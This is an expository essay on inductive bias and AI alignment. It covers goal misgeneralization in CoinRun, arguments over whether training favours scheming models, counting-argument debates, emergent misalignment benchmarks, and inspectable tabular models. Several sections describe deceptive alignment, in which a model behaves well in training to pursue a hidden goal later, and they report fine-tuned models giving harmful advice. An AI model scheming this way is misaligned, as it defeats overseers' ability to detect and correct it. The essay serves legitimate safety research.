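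Results on tabular data help in judging the common argument that training tends to produce whichever goal is simplest, because they show how much "simplest" depends on the learner. They cannot show how likely a dangerous outcome is.

### A coin at the end of every level

The standard demonstration uses small networks that play video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left of a level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

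They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it acts as if it had a different goal. The definition relies on behaviour alone. If τ is a record of what the agent did and R is a possible goal, then

P(R | τ) is proportional to p(τ | R) · P(R)

and some goal must explain the record better than a fixed rule without a goal does. Running past the coin makes "collect the coin" improbable, but it fits both "go right" and "go to the tall wall at the end". The researchers needed further tests to favour "go right".

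In another experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training data made colour a better guide than shape, so the preference came from the learner.

More varied data can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But developers must know which goals they need to tell apart to use this remedy. Another agent, trained in a maze with its reward, a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner, needed more variety. It kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

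Later work changed the learner instead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent reached the coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 56%. An agent that kept learning in the test levels, without any reward there, turned back for the coin where the standard agent got stuck. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies agents that ask an expert for help when a situation looks unfamiliar.

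### Why training might favour schemers

Moving the coin exposes the wrong goal in CoinRun. A scheming model would be harder to catch, because it would understand the training process and behave well during it in order to pursue a different goal later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that nobody could distinguish such a model from a well-intentioned one by its behaviour in training, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias. He expects training to produce the scheming model by default.

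Hubinger considers two ways the bias might work. One is that the result depends on the path training takes. Early in training, a model acquires rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as an imperfect coin detector, while it learns about the world. Eventually it has learned more about what the developers want than its substitute goals reflect, and gradient descent can improve performance by making the model use that knowledge.

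Training could replace the substitutes with a pointer to what the developers want. But the pointer has to be exactly right, and every error lowers performance. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother. Training could also turn a substitute into a long-term goal. A model that seeks coins far into the future does best by satisfying the training process now, so it immediately uses everything it knows about what the developers want. Hubinger considers this the shorter path. Once a model has such a goal, training barely changes it, because any long-term goal produces the same good behaviour.

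The other possibility is that training finds the simplest solution almost regardless of the path it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly towards this view, partly because Mingard and colleagues had found that trained networks resemble random networks that fit the same data. Peleg and Hein's later experiments with few training examples weaken that evidence.

Joe Carlsmith makes the corresponding argument in his 2023 report on scheming. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas almost any long-term goal can motivate a schemer. So there are "more" schemers, and some of their goals may be very simple. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, that the many routes to scheming are a reason to take it seriously, and he concedes that this version isn't especially principled.

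### Does counting goals prove anything?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalize. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data. Nearly all of them are useless on new problems, yet the network generalized.

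Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that explicitly rewarded networks for failing on held-out data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary training reached 98.5%. Something about ordinary training must therefore favour solutions that generalise, however few they are.

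Giving every possibility the same probability also leads to contradictions. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer depends on how one draws the chord:

- from two random points on the circle, 1/3
- through a random point on a radius, at right angles to it, 1/2
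- around a random midpoint inside the circle, 1/4

In the same way, the share of goals that are "bad" depends on how we list them, unless the list reflects how training selects goals.

Steven Byrnes and others replied to Belrose and Pope in the comments that one should count the programs or network weights that produce a function, rather than the functions themselves. Suppose all programs are 20 bits long. A rule that takes 10 bits to write leaves 10 bits free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 programs implement it, while a rule that needs all 20 bits has only one. This count favours simple rules, much as random network weights do, and therefore predicts that networks generalize.

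Byrnes argues that the corrected count still favours the wrong goals, because helpfulness is just one of a very long list of possible goals, and a model able to scheme would behave well in training with almost any of them. This argument answers the comparison with overfitting, but it assumes that the list reflects what a network can easily learn. Belrose and Pope object that if "simple" just means "likely to result from training", nobody can tell by intuition which goals are simple.

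The comparison between overfitting and scheming has another weakness. Ordinary tests reveal overfitting because an overfitted network gives wrong answers to new questions, but a scheming model would answer them correctly for as long as that served its goal. The success of networks on test data shows that training has a helpful bias, but not that this bias works against scheming.

The CoinRun results are some evidence that inductive bias often matches what people intend. One commenter points out that the agent learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange rules would also fit a training set with a few randomly placed coins. Byrnes replies that such agents are far too limited to scheme. A network that can scheme may not learn the same goal.

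Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of the counting argument doesn't justify such a low figure, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming. To justify it, they need evidence about the inductive biases of neural networks, which makes the research on tabular data relevant.

### What the tables add

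One of their arguments relies on spectral bias. They argue that networks tend to learn functions that change slowly, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. But the work on tabular data shows that whether a function changes slowly depends on how its inputs are represented. For example, a numerical embedding can move two neighbouring ages far apart, which makes a sharp change between them easy to fit.

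A small difference between two prompts could likewise become a large difference inside a language model, because the model builds its own representation of the text over many layers. Whether scheming requires a rapidly varying function depends on that representation, so we cannot determine it from networks' general preference for low frequencies.

The claim that schemers have simpler goals also leaves unspecified which learner those goals are simpler for. A threshold on one column is simpler for a tree than for a rotation-invariant network, and the simplest goal may likewise depend on the learner. A comparison with invented numbers shows how prior learning could change which goal is simplest in CoinRun.

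| Goal | Learner that starts from pixels | Learner that already has a coin detector |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 20 bits | 20 bits |
| Go to the coin | 5,020 bits | 20 bits |

A learner that starts from pixels has to build a coin detector before it can pursue the coin. If pretraining has already supplied the detector, the two goals are equally easy to specify. A language model pretrained on human writing may already have many concepts, including some close to what its developers want, which would make the intended goal easier to specify. But the same pretraining also makes other goals easier to specify and supplies the knowledge of AI training that a schemer would need, so it could help or hurt alignment.

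The experiments on tables measured predictions, so applying their results to goals is an inference. The activation function, the optimizer and the pretraining data can each affect which function a network learns when several fit the data adequately. We therefore can't infer much about a particular network from a claim about which functions neural networks in general tend to learn.

Even a precise measure of simplicity may not be enough to predict how a network generalizes. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* compared networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions on pictures of house numbers. Their accuracy differed at the same measured complexity, so the measure missed something that affects generalization. For a simplicity argument about goals to be useful, researchers would have to choose the measure in advance and use it to predict which goal a network learns. They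 could test such predictions in a game like CoinRun by starting from networks with different pretraining and leaving the rewards unchanged.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models already provide a related test. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. The training examples fitted both "write insecure code" and "behave badly", and the model partly learned the broader pattern.

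Turner, Soligo and colleagues developed simpler versions of the experiment in 2025, some of which changed the model along only one direction in each layer they trained. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work in which Soligo's group found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. This may be because the narrow solution needs an extra condition to restrict the bad behaviour to one subject.

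Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-behaved solution by changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate rises and falls during training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. The largest difference in alignment score between such runs shrank as they evaluated more answers, which suggests it was mostly noise. They found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to find, but they tested only one model on one dataset and changed only the schedule.

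The effect also varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour. They excluded test questions from the subject of the fine-tuning and scored the change in each behaviour as

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5 because it closes half of the gap to 100%. The table shows averages over the datasets, with the change in the models' scores on three ability tests.

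| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Ability, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Every model had the same training data and settings, so most of the variation must come from the models themselves. Their size doesn't explain it. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability. Qwen3.8 may have scored near zero because the fine-tuning method changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination had only one training run, so the results don't show how much chance matters.

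The benchmark also casts doubt on the idea of a single "bad disposition". Earlier studies usually measured the share of misaligned answers to a few standard questions. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates of misaligned answers on eight such questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' scores differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers tracked the overall amount of change well, but models with the same rate often misbehaved in different ways.

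Superficial features of the data can also produce misleading results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Forty examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the bad advice, and another round of bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again.

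As with tabular foundation models, earlier training seems to supply much of the bias. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal response to each question before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. When they fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. Part of the effect may therefore come from forgetting earlier safety training rather than learning a bad disposition.

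The parallel with tables has limits. A tabular foundation model keeps its weights fixed when it reads a new table, whereas fine-tuning changes a language model's weights and can erase earlier learning. Poor data may also do less harm to tabular models. Shaheen and colleagues pretrained a network on a strong table and a weak one together and got an average ROC AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.918 for the strong table alone and 0.814 for the weak one. The weak table offered few useful tasks, but it didn't train the network to do the opposite of what the strong table required, whereas bad advice does conflict with a language model's earlier training.

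### From tables to agents

No experiment on small tables could produce a scheming model. A boosted-tree model has no representation of its own training and no plans beyond the current row. Its predictions usually don't affect which rows it receives next, whereas an agent's actions change the situations it will face. For example, an agent that mistakenly avoids a place may never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

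A tree's advantage on tabular data comes from columns, such as age or income, that have a meaning before training starts. Language models receive text instead and have to construct their features from it. Adam can give a transformer's internal axes a special role, so orientation may still matter there, but this doesn't show that those axes correspond to goals.

Accuracy rankings don't help distinguish a schemer from a well-intentioned model, because by assumption both perform equally well in training. D'Amour and colleagues showed that models with nearly equal test scores can behave differently under new conditions, but the models they studied had no hidden goals. To get evidence about scheming, researchers have to test how systems capable of it behave in varied situations and study what happens inside them.

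### Can high-stakes decisions use models people can inspect?

Banks, courts and hospitals already use tabular data to make decisions about people, so the evidence applies directly to those decisions. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that such decisions should rely on models people can inspect, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, and one that sometimes disagrees is wrong about the model in those cases. She also argued that simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones on tables with meaningful columns.

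An explainable boosting machine is one such model. It uses boosting to learn a separate curve for each feature, plus a limited number of terms for pairs of features. With two features, its score is

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₁₂(age, income)

Anyone can plot these terms and see how much each contributes to a decision. Suppose a hospital's records show that pneumonia patients with asthma die less often, because doctors treat them sooner. An accurate model will learn that asthma lowers the risk, and the same pattern will appear in a random test split. In an explainable boosting machine, a doctor can see that term and correct it before the hospital uses the model to decide who can go home.

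The lead of pretrained networks weakens Rudin's point about accuracy, because the best opaque models are now better than they were in 2019. The TabArena results give a rough idea of the accuracy gap. Tuned and ensembled LightGBM had an average improvability of 17.1%, which on a two-class dataset could mean a ROC AUC of 0.900 where the best model reaches 0.917. LightGBM is not an inspectable model, and an explainable boosting machine could do worse than LightGBM if the target depends on interactions among many features, or just as well if the target is nearly additive.

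But TabArena uses random splits, and a hospital may need a model for patients at a new site or in a later year. On grouped tables, conventional models tuned on the data still beat pretrained ones in mid-2026, so choosing an inspectable model may sacrifice less accuracy there. Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards doesn't depend on how much accuracy is lost.

The sensible test is to compare both kinds of model on the table in question, with a split that imitates the intended use. If the difference is within the margin of error, developers have little reason to accept an opaque model. If the pretrained network is clearly better, its predictions can help them find an interaction that the inspectable model lacks. Developers could also train an explainable boosting machine to imitate the network, much as Prior Labs trains tree ensembles to do. The copy might lose some accuracy, but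 it would replace the network, so people could inspect the model that makes the decisions.
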